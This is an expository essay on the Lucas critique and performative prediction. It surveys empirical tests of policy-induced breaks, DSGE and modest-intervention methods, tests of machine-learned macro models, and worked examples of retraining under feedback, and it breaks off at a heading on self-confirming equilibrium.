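Even a famous change of policy can be hard to detect in the data. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its operating procedures and set out to bring inflation down. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted an equation for the Fed's interest rate to earlier data, and its typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points after the change. They ran two formal tests for a break at that date, but one gave only moderate evidence and the other gave none. A search that didn't specify the date in advance also found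 no significant break. They still assumed there was one, largely because they knew what the Fed had done. A later test that used their whole model gave stronger evidence of a break.

### Two decades of tests

Ericsson and Irons (1995) conducted the first survey of the evidence in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*. They collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper, and recorded how each one used the paper and what evidence it offered. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Their own test on British money demand went against it, as did numerous other studies. Most economists had evidently accepted the critique because of its logic.

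Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined whether the super-exogeneity test can detect the effects of the Lucas critique when they are present. He generated data from an artificial economy in which the critique held and mattered, then ran the test on those data. In small samples the test could not detect the effects. The many results against the critique might therefore reflect weak tests, although Lindé's artificial economy could not show how strong the effects are in the real one.

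Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's artificial economy did not closely resemble the American one, and that Lindé had tested very simple equations for consumption and money demand. Rudebusch built his own artificial economies from estimates on American data. In three of them, people looked ahead to varying degrees. Halfway through each simulation, the central bank switched from the Fed's estimated earlier rule to its estimated later one. Everybody recognised and believed the new rule at once, which should have made the break as easy as possible to detect. He then fitted a standard reduced-form model, which used only past values, to 120 quarters on either side of the switch.

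The critique was true by construction in those three economies, yet the Chow test found a break in only 4 to 16 percent of samples. It would have found one in about 5 percent by chance. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose from 16 to 45 percent. He concluded that the Fed's rule had changed substantially but that reduced-form models had barely changed in response. The estimated coefficients had moved only a little, so he did not blame the test for finding few breaks.

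It is debatable whether the coefficients changed only a little. In one of Rudebusch's model economies, the coefficients on past inflation sum to 0.90 under one of the earlier rules and 0.73 under the corresponding later one. Taken on its own, the first equation implies that a one-point push every quarter would eventually raise inflation by 10 points (1/0.10), and the second implies 3.7 points (1/0.27). Rudebusch judged the difference modest because the whole system, including output and interest rates, responded to shocks in similar ways under all the rules.

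Rudebusch's experiment also left out constants. He acknowledged that a lower inflation target would shift the constant in the inflation equation and called this an obvious effect of the Lucas critique, but he set it aside. Shifts in the mean like this one do the most damage to forecasts. Such a shift also broke the trade-off in Lucas's example of steady inflation, where expected inflation rose while the slope stayed the same. Rudebusch's results are therefore good evidence that slopes were fairly stable, but they provide little evidence about levels.

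Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another weakness in the tests. Chow's formula assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the break. But American inflation and output became much calmer in the 1980s, and the change in policy may have been one reason. Averaging the noise of the turbulent and calm periods can make a change look small even if it would stand out in the calm period.

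In their simulations, the ordinary Chow test detected instability in the inflation and output equations at most 10 percent of the time. After they corrected for the change in noise, the detection rate was about five times as high, though still unsatisfactory for output. They report that the same correction reversed the result on actual American data, which then supported the Lucas critique.

The two simulations differ most in how they treat the 1970s. Several estimates suggest that the Fed raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation in that decade, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. In the standard theory, such a weak response lets expectations of inflation become self-fulfilling. Rudebusch's method could not handle such a rule, so he raised the Fed's early response to slightly more than one for one and raised the later response in proportion.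 Lubik and Surico kept the weak response. When they simulated a switch between two rules that were both strong enough to prevent self-fulfilling expectations, their correction made much less difference. How much the ordinary tests can mislead therefore depends partly on how weakly the Fed responded to inflation before Volcker.

### Were forward-looking models more stable?

Economists hoped to escape the critique with forward-looking models, in which people's expectations of future inflation and output affect what they do now. Estrella and Fuhrer compared these with backward-looking models, which use only past values. They split American data from 1966 to 1997 at several known changes at the Fed and tested whether each model's equations for inflation and output stayed the same.

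The backward-looking model passed at every split. Differences as large as those Estrella and Fuhrer observed would have arisen by chance at least 19 percent of the time. A simple forward-looking model failed, with differences that would have arisen by chance less than one time in ten million, and a version with more flexible errors failed at the 5 percent level. When they searched for a break at an unknown date, the backward-looking model also failed, at about the 2 percent level, but by a much smaller margin than its rivals.

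The simple forward-looking model failed the stability test only because its constants shifted. Once Estrella and Fuhrer let the average levels of inflation and output change, they could no longer reject stability. The rest of the model was still poor, because its predictions of inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation even in the years used to fit it.

Estrella and Fuhrer's result counts more against forward-looking models, a popular remedy for the problem Lucas identified, than against his criticism itself. A forward-looking model that describes people's goals or expectations wrongly will be unstable. The backward-looking model's success is harder for Lucas's followers to explain, because it was the type he had warned about. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that economists should test every model for stability before using it to evaluate policy, however strong its theoretical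 basis.

In a newer study, *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested along the global financial crisis*, Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020) examined American money demand from 1990 to 2015. During the 2008 crisis, the Fed cut interest rates almost to zero and began quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds on a huge scale. Its assets grew from about 900 billion dollars to 4.5 trillion. The researchers rejected super-exogeneity and read this as support for Lucas. Their study has the advantage of a larger policy change than earlier studies had to work with. But the Fed was responding to a panic, which may itself have changed how much money people wanted to hold. The result shows that the money demand relationship was unstable, but the cause remains uncertain.

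### The dispute over the 1970s

In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time, a combination called stagflation. Inflation peaked at 12 percent in December 1974 and at more than 14 percent in March 1980, and unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975 (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*). Lucas and Sargent blamed inflationary policy, which people had come to expect, and the Keynesian models behind it. Keynesian economists mostly blamed supply shocks, meaning sudden rises in the cost of oil, food and raw materials.

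In a 1982 letter to Stanley Fischer, a Keynesian at MIT, Lucas separated the question of whether changing parameters were a serious problem for the standard models from the question of whether they were the main reason for those models' bad forecasts in the 1970s. Fischer accepted the logic of the critique but wanted evidence on both questions. When Lucas claimed there was a mountain of it, Fischer replied that he had seen "examples, not empirical demonstrations". *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) recounts this exchange and the Keynesians' tests.

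Several of the tests looked for a break in the Phillips curve. Alan Blinder estimated how American inflation depended on unemployment and past inflation between 1955 and 1987, using past inflation as a stand-in for expected inflation. He found no significant change in the equation's coefficients. Robert Gordon and Stephen King used data from 1954 to 1980 and found a break in money supply growth in 1967 but none in the inflation equation, which is the pattern super-exogeneity requires.

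To study the Volcker years, Olivier Blanchard took a Phillips curve that forecasters had estimated in 1978 and added later data one year at a time. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. But the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates did change, and he thought the Lucas critique applied there. Perhaps bond traders, who lose money quickly if they misjudge the Fed, revised their expectations sooner than people setting wages.

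Others measured how much output was lost in bringing inflation down. If people had quickly come to expect lower inflation, the loss should have been smaller than the old models predicted. Three studies found that the output lost for each point of inflation was about what economists had estimated in the late 1970s. Bennett McCallum objected that Lucas's argument applies only if people believe the new policy, and they may have doubted that the Fed would persist. His objection is reasonable, but economists could use it after the fact to explain away any equation that stayed stable. Testing it requires separate evidence of what people believed, such as surveys or bond yields.

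The Keynesians' evidence for supply shocks came mainly from simulations. Lawrence Klein reported that in the Wharton model, a large forecasting model he had helped to develop, an ordinary fiscal stimulus produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while a rise in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein ran six scenarios through another large model to see which could reproduce the pattern of 1969 to 1974. Several, including monetary policy, accounted for the rise in inflation, but only the energy crisis accounted for both inflation and unemployment.

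These simulations show that an oil shock could have produced stagflation. They are much weaker evidence that changed expectations did not produce it, because the estimated equations stay fixed in such simulations, which therefore cannot show the effect Lucas described. An explanation based only on oil also fits the dates poorly, since the period Eckstein wanted to explain began in 1969 and the first oil shock did not come until October 1973.

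The Phillips curve that passed the tests also differed somewhat from the one Lucas had attacked. Fischer agreed that the curve had needed a term for expected inflation, as Friedman and Phelps had argued, and Blinder said that the major models fitted the 1970s fairly well once they included both expectations and supply shocks. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. Oil and food prices probably explain much of the sudden rise in both inflation and unemployment after 1973, and the neglect of expectations explains why the original curve offered no lasting trade-off. The Keynesians' tests showed little sign that the improved equation changed when policy did, which supports them on a narrower point.

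### What a failed test can show

A test that fails to find a break is only as informative as its chance of finding a real one. Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that policy changed a relationship and that it did not. She uses a test that detects a real change 10 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and it finds nothing. That result had a probability of 0.90 if there was a change and 0.95 if there was not, so the probability of a change falls only from 50 percent to

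0.90/(0.90 + 0.95) = 49 percent.

If the test could detect a real change 80 percent of the time, the same result would lower the probability to 17 percent. According to simulations by Rudebusch and by Lubik and Surico, many of the tests used as evidence against Lucas were closer to the first, less sensitive kind.

The economist's result is more informative if she reports how large a change the data can rule out. Take the family that moved its estimate of its lasting income 40 percent of the way towards each year's pay. Suppose she estimates this fraction at 0.40 both before and after a new policy, with a standard error of 0.05 each time. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so she can rule out a change of more than about 0.14 in either direction. She can therefore rule out a shift to 0.10 or 0.80, the fractions that would have suited the family under other conditions. With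 standard errors of 0.25 she could rule out neither, although the estimates would be the same and a test would again find no break.

Even a precise result covers only the policies people have lived through. If the railway had once cut its checks from one journey in ten to one in eleven, the average fine per journey without a ticket would have fallen from 8 euros to about 7.30. That is still well above the 4-euro fare, so fare dodging might not have changed. The manager could have measured this effect perfectly and still been wrong about the effect of cutting checks to one journey in fifty.

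## Models built to survive a change of policy

The railway has no records of what passengers do when inspectors check one journey in fifty. The manager could predict their behaviour by working out what a sensible passenger would do, which is how structural models work. The manager could also avoid the problem by making only changes that passengers won't notice, or estimate their response from how they reacted to earlier surprises. Economists have tried all three approaches, and some now ask whether machine learning can make these predictions instead.

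### DSGE models

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is an artificial economy, subject to random shocks, in which households and firms make the best decisions they can. Households choose how much to work, spend and save over their lifetimes. Firms choose how much to produce and, in many versions, what to charge. The government and the central bank follow stated rules. The economist solves for decisions at which markets clear and people's expectations are right on average, as in Muth's hypothesis. The examples in Xu's *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) range from a textbook economy with 11 variables and two kinds of shock to the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model, which has 230 variables and 21 kinds of shock.

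Some numbers in such a model describe policy, and others describe tastes or technology. In a textbook version, households value spending next quarter at 99 percent of spending now, and 2.5 percent of the capital stock wears out each quarter. Suppose the central bank has been raising its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and an economist wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by 3 points instead. She replaces the 1.5 with 3, keeps the 99 percent and the 2.5 percent, and solves again for everyone's best decisions. She can use a DSGE model this way to calculate θ(λ), which she could not estimate from data on a single regime.

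Her answer assumes that the numbers she kept do not change when policy changes. Calling a number "tastes" or "technology" does not make it stable. Economists have long cited policy-invariant parameters as a reason to prefer DSGE models, and Francesco Sergi has traced the history of that claim.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested the assumption in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007). They estimated a DSGE model on American data and let some of its parameters drift. The Fed's rule changed over the period, as the theory allows, but the parameters that describe how firms set prices also changed, and they moved with inflation. Samuel Hurtado also found drift in supposedly structural parameters in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* (2014).

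Many DSGE models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices in any quarter, but that share might change with inflation. If shops reprint their price lists whenever their prices are 5 percent out of date, then at 2 percent inflation each shop does this every two and a half years, and about one in ten changes its prices in a given quarter. At 10 percent inflation each does it every six months, and the share is one in two. An economist who estimated the share at one in ten when inflation was low, and assumed that policy didn't affect it, would be making the mistake Lucas described, even though her model was designed to avoid it. She would expect prices to respond more slowly than they would under the new policy, and so would overestimate how much extra output an inflationary policy could produce.

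The link with inflation doesn't prove that policy moved these parameters. Oil prices also affected inflation, and a constant parameter can appear to drift if something else in the model is wrong. The modeller can also use a more basic parameter, by treating the cost of reprinting a price list as constant and letting firms decide when to pay it. That would probably help with this problem, though the new parameter would need testing too.

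### Modest interventions

In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz argued that a model is structural only for a certain class of changes, and that the class is smaller when the model assumes less. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, applied this idea to central banks. They asked which interest-rate changes are small enough that people will not conclude the policy regime has changed, so that an economist can predict their effects with a reduced-form model of most of the economy.

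On the railway, passengers judge the regime from how often they meet an inspector. Suppose a commuter is 98 percent sure that the railway still checks one journey in ten, and the only alternative she considers is one in fifty. After n journeys without a check, the odds in favour of the old rate are

49 × (0.90/0.98)ⁿ to 1.

After ten such journeys she is still about 95 percent sure of the old rate. After 46, or roughly a month of commuting, she thinks the two rates are about equally likely. So the manager could withdraw the inspectors for a week without changing her behaviour much, but not for a season.

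Leeper and Zha built the same kind of learning into a simulated economy. The central bank follows one of two regimes, with money growing by about 3 percent a year in one and 13 percent in the other. People cannot observe the regime, so they infer it from money growth. An intervention has a direct effect, which it would have even if people's beliefs about the regime stayed the same. If those beliefs change, it also has a further effect, and only this one involves the Lucas critique.

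Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effect is well below two standard deviations of the effects that ordinary policy surprises have over the same period. Suppose the central bank pushes money growth up by two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. If each push raised the price level by the same amount, the 48 pushes would add up to 32 times the effect of a one-standard-deviation push. Forty-eight ordinary surprises, some up and some down, would typically add up to only √48, or about 6.9, times that effect. The ratio is about 4.6, far above 2, so the intervention is not modest even though no single month looks unusual. Leeper and Zha's full calculation gives 4.53.

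In that simulation, people started out 98 percent sure of the low-growth regime and ended up only 4 percent sure. Their changed expectations reduced output by nearly 4 percent, which almost cancelled the direct boost. Leeper and Zha then concentrated the same total push in the first four months, at eight standard deviations a month. People quickly became almost certain that the regime had changed, but returned to their old belief once the pushes stopped, and after four years the effect of changed expectations was tiny. So persistence damaged the forecasts more than size did, at least for a policymaker who cares about horizons of two years or more.

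The statistic can give false alarms. When Leeper and Zha used two regimes closer to American experience, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 percent, the four-year intervention had a similar ratio but hardly changed people's beliefs. The statistic can also miss a real shift in beliefs when people already doubt the present regime will last, because even a small intervention may then change their minds.

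Many of the Fed's ordinary choices turned out to be modest. In the autumn of 1990, some Fed officials worried about recession and others about inflation. Leeper and Zha compared the Fed's actual policy, which lowered its interest rate from 8.20 percent in September to 6.91 percent in January, with a tighter policy that raised it to 8.95 percent. The tighter policy's ratio was at most about 1.5 for output, prices and unemployment. Yet that policy would have raised the estimated chance of negative growth in 1991 from 27 to 53 percent, and the chance of inflation below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993 from 36 to 57 percent. A change can therefore be too small to alter people's beliefs and still matter a great deal to the officials choosing it.

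Holding the rate at 8.20 percent for four years, by contrast, would have been far from modest, with a ratio for output of about −7. The Fed usually moves its rate as the economy changes, so keeping it fixed would have required larger and larger departures from its habits. Central banks nevertheless often publish forecasts that assume an unchanged rate.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, regard this kind of analysis as sensible for modest changes over short horizons, and their results show how it fails for larger changes or longer horizons. They asked which path of the Fed's interest rate would best have stabilised output and inflation in 2006 and 2007 if every quarter's rate had come as a surprise. The rate was 3.98 percent at the end of 2005. When they used their best single estimate of how policy works, the recommended rate reached 15.2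 percent in the second quarter and 16.2 percent in the seventh. Lenders and borrowers would not keep treating such rates as surprises. Adding a penalty for abrupt changes made the recommended path much more gradual.

If officials regularly use the procedure to choose their surprises, people may also learn the procedure itself. Leeper and Zha checked January 1994, shortly before the Fed began a series of rate rises, for signs of this and found none. That is reassuring, but it covers only one month, and a central bank that wanted to change its rule permanently would still need another method.

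### Imitating a new rule with measured surprises

In 2023 Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way to evaluate a new policy rule without specifying a full structural model. In many economic models, a rule affects people only through the path of policy they expect, so people behave the same way under any two rules that lead them to expect the same path. An economist can therefore imitate a new rule using policy surprises whose effects she has already measured. She combines surprises about current and future policy so that the expected path matches the one the new rule would produce. All the news arrives at the start, so the method doesn't require people to be surprised again every quarter.

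Lucas's tax credit example shows how this works. Without a credit, a year's use of the 1,000-dollar machine costs the firm 290 dollars. A 10 percent credit that everyone knows will last one year lowers the cost by 114 dollars, to 176. News of a credit that will apply next year but not this year raises this year's cost by 85 dollars, to 375. Suppose firms want 1 percent more capital for every 10-dollar drop in that cost. The economist has never seen a permanent credit, but she has seen desired capital rise by 11.4 percent after a one-year credit and fall by 8.5 percent after news of a future one.

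In its first year, a permanent credit is a credit now plus the expectation of one next year, so she adds the two responses and predicts a rise of 2.9 percent. The structural calculation gives the same answer, since a permanent credit lowers the cost by 29 dollars, to 261. But she did not need to know the interest rate, how fast machines wear out or how firms value used equipment.

Three assumptions make this possible. Responses must be linear, so that doubling a surprise doubles its effect and the effects of two surprises add up. The policy rule must affect behavior only through the policy path people expect. And the economist must have measured enough different surprises. Two were enough for the tax credit because only this year's and next year's credit affected the cost. If firms looked ten years ahead, she would generally need a separate surprise for each year.

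The second assumption fails in part of Lucas's own work. The method would handle steady inflation, because output in his example depends on the gap between actual and expected inflation. But it would fail when the government creates unpredictable bursts of spending. Prices in general become noisier, so the bakers respond less to every price surprise, even if they expect the same average path of policy as before. No combination of responses measured in the calmer period would show this weaker response.

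The hardest requirement to meet is often getting enough well-measured surprises. Kitagawa and Martinalli used three series, one from a narrative study of the Fed's decisions and two from market interest rates. With three surprises, they could set the expected interest rate at only three dates in an eight-quarter plan, and their estimates determined the rates in the other quarters. The effects of the third surprise were very uncertain, partly because the Fed rarely made pure announcements about future policy in the years they studied. For a fair number of the parameter values that fitted the data, the third surprise had little overall effect on the path of interest rates. They discarded the worst of these cases.

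This uncertainty changed the advice. When Kitagawa and Martinalli treated their best estimate as exact, the recommended announcement for 2006 and 2007 brought the interest rate below 3 percent from the fourth quarter, a looser policy than the Fed's. When they averaged over the uncertainty, the recommended policy was tighter than the Fed's in all eight quarters. So even where McKay and Wolf's method answers the Lucas critique in principle, ordinary measurement error can reverse its recommendation.

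### Can learned models escape the critique?

A machine-learned model is usually reduced-form, but it might avoid the problem if it were trained on data from many policy regimes. If the railway had tried a dozen rates of checking, a flexible model could learn how fare dodging varies with the rate, without a theory of how passengers behave. National economies rarely provide such data, so researchers have used simulations.

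Xu's 2026 preprint tests several learned models, from a linear equation to transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), on data from eight DSGE economies. Each model predicts the economy's next state from its current state and the coming quarter's shocks. After training on ordinary quarters under one policy rule, the models predicted other ordinary quarters accurately. When Xu made the shocks five times as large, errors rose to up to about 40 times their usual level. In the simplest economy, a transformer's typical error was 3.8 times a variable's ordinary standard deviation, compared with about 0.25 times for the linear equation.

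The policy rule had not changed, so those errors are not an example of the Lucas critique. They are closer to the insurer's problem with a flood missing from the records. Xu tested the critique separately by changing the rule. The table gives a transformer's typical error after each change, in the same units. The third column shows the error when the transformer was trained under the old rule only, and the last column shows the error when it was trained on data the DSGE model generated under several rules and shock sizes.

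| Simulated economy | Change of policy | Error, old rule only | Error, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook economy | Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Job search | More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| New firms | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Economy with sticky prices | Central bank responds twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
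| Two countries | Central banks also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The errors were large only where the new rule moved the economy into conditions absent from the training data. More generous benefits, for instance, raised unemployment above its old range. A central bank that responds more strongly to inflation keeps the economy within a narrower range, so the training data from the old rule already included similar conditions. Xu presents all of this as the Lucas critique, but the pattern suggests that the large errors came more from unfamiliar conditions than from changed decision rules. The error was fairly small where conditions stayed similar to those in the training data, which is broadly in line with Rudebusch's finding that reduced-form models barely changed when the Fed's rule did.

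Varied training data cut the error by a factor of 10 to 280 where the rule moved the economy's range, according to Xu's summary, though the detailed results include a reduction by a factor of about 670 for the linear equation in the economy with new firms. The amount of data stayed the same, so the gain came from its variety. However, the neural networks trained this way became less accurate in ordinary quarters.

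But the varied data included the rule that Xu then used for the test. The DSGE model had already calculated how people would respond to that rule, and the learned models were trained on the results, so they did not have to predict responses to an unfamiliar rule. A harder test would train them under several rules and test them under one missing from their training data. Xu describes such a test but has not yet reported its results. The preprint also doesn't compare the DSGE data with equally varied data from a source without economic theory, so it cannot show how much the theory contributed.

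In the informal blog post *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer on data from a simulated New Keynesian economy, a DSGE economy in which prices adjust slowly. They then changed the economy's parameters to settings the transformer had not seen and used it to predict output, inflation and interest rates. Its predictions followed all three closely over 50 periods, although they underestimated the most extreme movements.

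It did less well at tracing the effect of a single shock. Its predictions generally had the right direction at first and roughly the right size in the long run, but in between they overshot, swung back and forth and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a serious weakness for a central bank, because much of its work is judging when a change in interest rates will take effect. Gupta and Imas concluded that transformers weaken the critique in practice but do not remove it.

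Even this mixed result may overstate the transformer's performance. Readers pointed out that the transformer received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs, while the old-style regression it beat did not. Nobody has this information about a real economy. Gupta and Imas then ran a second experiment in which the transformer saw only the observable variables, and it clearly outperformed a standard statistical filter. That comparison is fairer, but it measured forecast errors, and good forecasts are weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy, as Lucas argued.

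In both tests, the simulator was correct by construction. Xu's varied data, for example, came from the same DSGE model that generated the test. If real firms change their prices more often when inflation is high, but the simulator assumes that they do not, a model trained on its data will copy the error. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a transformer trained on a mixture of real data and millions of simulated histories from a DSGE model, which then forecast the actual economy through 2025. The real data could correct some of the simulator's mistakes about policies that people have already experienced, but there are no real data to correct its mistakes about a policy that nobody has tried.

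## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Morgenstern's 1928 argument against economic forecasting is hard to answer because people also react to a corrected forecast, so correcting for their reaction does not obviously help. The pollster in the earlier example thought a candidate had a 95 percent chance of winning, and publishing that figure cut the chance to about 59 percent. If the pollster had published 59 percent instead, voters would have reacted much less and the chance would have been about 94 percent.

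### When a public forecast can come true

Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecast can be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections. In the pollster's case, the correct forecast is 79 percent, because under the formula used earlier, publishing it lowers the candidate's chance from 95 percent to 79 percent.

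A graph shows why such a number has to exist. The horizontal axis is the published forecast, from 0 to 100 percent, and the vertical axis is the candidate's chance of winning once people have reacted, on the same scale. A forecast comes true where the curve of reactions meets the diagonal, the line on which the two values are equal. In this example, forecasts of 0 and 100 percent both produce a chance of 50 percent, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If the curve has no gaps, it must cross the diagonal somewhere, at what mathematicians call a fixed point.

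The argument works only if the outcome is bounded, so that the curve cannot leave the square. If sales always came out one unit higher than the forecast, however high the forecast, no forecast would be right. Muth's rational expectations are a fixed point of the same kind, in which people's expectations come true on average once everyone has acted on them.

The argument also holds only if the reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. Many institutions break this condition by acting on cutoffs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a threshold. Suppose a pupil has a 40 percent chance of graduating without help and 70 percent with it, and the school helps everyone with a forecast below 50 percent. Any forecast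 below 50 percent then raises the pupil's chance to 70 percent, while a forecast of 50 percent or more leaves it at 40. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single forecast is right.

The same paper shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising. If the school's software gave a forecast of 49 percent to about a third of these pupils, chosen at random, and 50 percent to the rest, the average forecast and the graduation rate would both be just under 50 percent. The paper proves that forecasters can use trial and error to find randomised forecasts that are right on average, even without knowing how people react. But this would not help an individual pupil much, because 70 percent of pupils with a forecast of 49 percent would graduate, compared with only 40 percent of those with a forecast of 50 percent.

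In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Performative prediction

A machine-learning model makes separate predictions for many people, and its developers usually refit it as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the older analysis to such models. In the paper's example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

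Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use. Here θ stands for the numbers that define the model, not for features of the economy as in Lucas's equations. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

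A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from D(θ) better, so developers who refit it to those data will get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. To compare two models by this standard, developers must test each one on the data that it would itself produce.

θ appears twice in the formula, so there are two ways to reduce the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, call them learning and steering. A developer who is learning fits the existing data better, while one who is steering changes people's behaviour so that it becomes easier to predict. Steering requires reach. A traffic service with millions of users can shift the traffic it predicts, but a small competitor can do little more than learn.

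### A model that retrains past its best point

Suppose a streaming service forecasts the same audience, θ thousand viewers, for each new documentary, and promotes the films in proportion to the forecast. Without promotion, a documentary's audience in thousands has mean 10 and variance σ². Promotion adds θ thousand viewers for half of the films and none for the others, and nobody can tell in advance which films will benefit. The audience then has mean 10 + 0.5θ and variance σ² + 0.25θ².

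The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the average miss:

σ² + 0.25θ² + (10 − 0.5θ)².

The service starts with a forecast of 0, so it promotes nothing and observes an average audience of 10,000. It raises its forecast to 10,000, and the resulting promotion increases the average audience to 15,000. The service then raises its forecast to 15,000, then to 17,500, and so on towards 20,000.

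| Forecast in use (thousands) | Average audience (thousands) | Squared error above σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 62.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 78.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 |

A forecast of 20,000 is performatively stable, because it produces an average audience of 20,000. The performatively optimal forecast is 10,000, which the service reached when it first retrained the model. Its engineers would then have seen that films were drawing 5,000 more viewers than forecast, and they would have corrected the model. Each further correction increased the error, because heavier promotion made audiences less predictable. The final model is no more accurate than the original one, which forecast an audience of zero.

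The optimal forecast is too low by 5,000 viewers on average. Its error is smaller only because the service promotes less and audiences vary less. Squared error does not measure whether that is good for viewers or film-makers.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not change too much in response to the model.

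"Performative Prediction" measures the reaction with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The sensitivity ε is the largest such distance per unit of change in the model. When the streaming service raises its forecast by 1,000 viewers, half of the films gain 1,000 viewers and the others gain none. The average change is 500 viewers, so ε is 0.5.

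The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount γ everywhere, so each dataset has a single best model. Finally, the loss must be smooth, meaning a change in the data changes its slope by at most β times as much. Without smoothness, a tiny shift in the data could move the best model a long way. For squared error, γ and β are both 2.

Retraining converges if

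ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the streaming example this factor is 0.5, so the distance from 20 falls from 20 to 10, then to 5 and 2.5.

Now suppose that a navigation app forecasts that a route will take θ minutes longer than usual. Drivers avoid the route when the forecast is high, so the average delay is 10 − 1.2θ minutes, where a negative delay means a faster journey than usual. Starting from a forecast of 0, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 and 15.9. A forecast of about 4.5 minutes would come true, but because ε is 1.2, each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that value by 1.2.

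If the loss is not strongly convex, even a very weak reaction to the model can keep retraining from converging. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times θ. The best model is −1 when the outcome is positive and 1 when it is negative. Each choice reverses the sign of the outcome, so retraining switches between the two extremes forever, however small ε is.

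*Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. It may still converge, because the theorem covers the worst case. For example, if promotion changed only how much audience sizes varied and not their average, the best forecast would stay the same. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes the convexity requirement by measuring sensitivity to a model's predictions.

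Older data can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier versions of a model reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems. For example, if the navigation app always retrains on equal amounts of data from its last two versions, its forecasts go 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1, 3.0 and 5.2, and eventually settle near 4.5.

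A forecaster can converge on a stable model that still has a large error, as the streaming service did. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are close when sensitivity is low and the loss does not change too quickly with the data. If promotion had worked for only one documentary in twenty, for example, the stable forecast would have been about 10.5, and the optimum would still have been 10.

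### Systems that respond slowly or remember

The basic theorem assumes that introducing a given model always leads to the same data, regardless of which models came before it. But people take time to notice a forecast and change their habits. Brown and colleagues, in 2022 work cited by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, allowed the data to change over time after a model is introduced and proved that retraining still converges under a generalised version of the sensitivity condition.

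The outcome then depends on how often the developers retrain the app. Suppose that each week the delay on the navigation app's route moves only halfway toward the level that the latest forecast will eventually produce. If the app retrains every week, its forecasts go 10, 4, 4.6 and settle near 4.5. If it waits each time until drivers have finished adjusting, the forecasts go 10, −2, 12.4 and diverge as before. Weekly retraining works better here, even though drivers are still adjusting, because it keeps the app from overcorrecting.

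Slow responses also make it easy to underestimate a model's effects. If the streaming service raised its forecast from 0 to 10 and only half the effect of the new promotion appeared in the first month, a test that month would show an average audience of 12,500 instead of the eventual 15,000.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 paper by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust and so weaken the effect of later predictions. If bad forecasts from the navigation app halved the drivers' response from 1.2 to 0.6, retraining would start to converge. But as the forecasts improved, drivers might trust them again, and the swings could return.

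Other extensions cover several models learning at once, or models learning from their own output. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* cites a 2025 study of competing mortgage lenders that proved convergence in one setting with several models. For generative models trained partly on their own output, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a proof that retraining converges if the amount of generated data is small enough.

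### Self-confirming equilibrium

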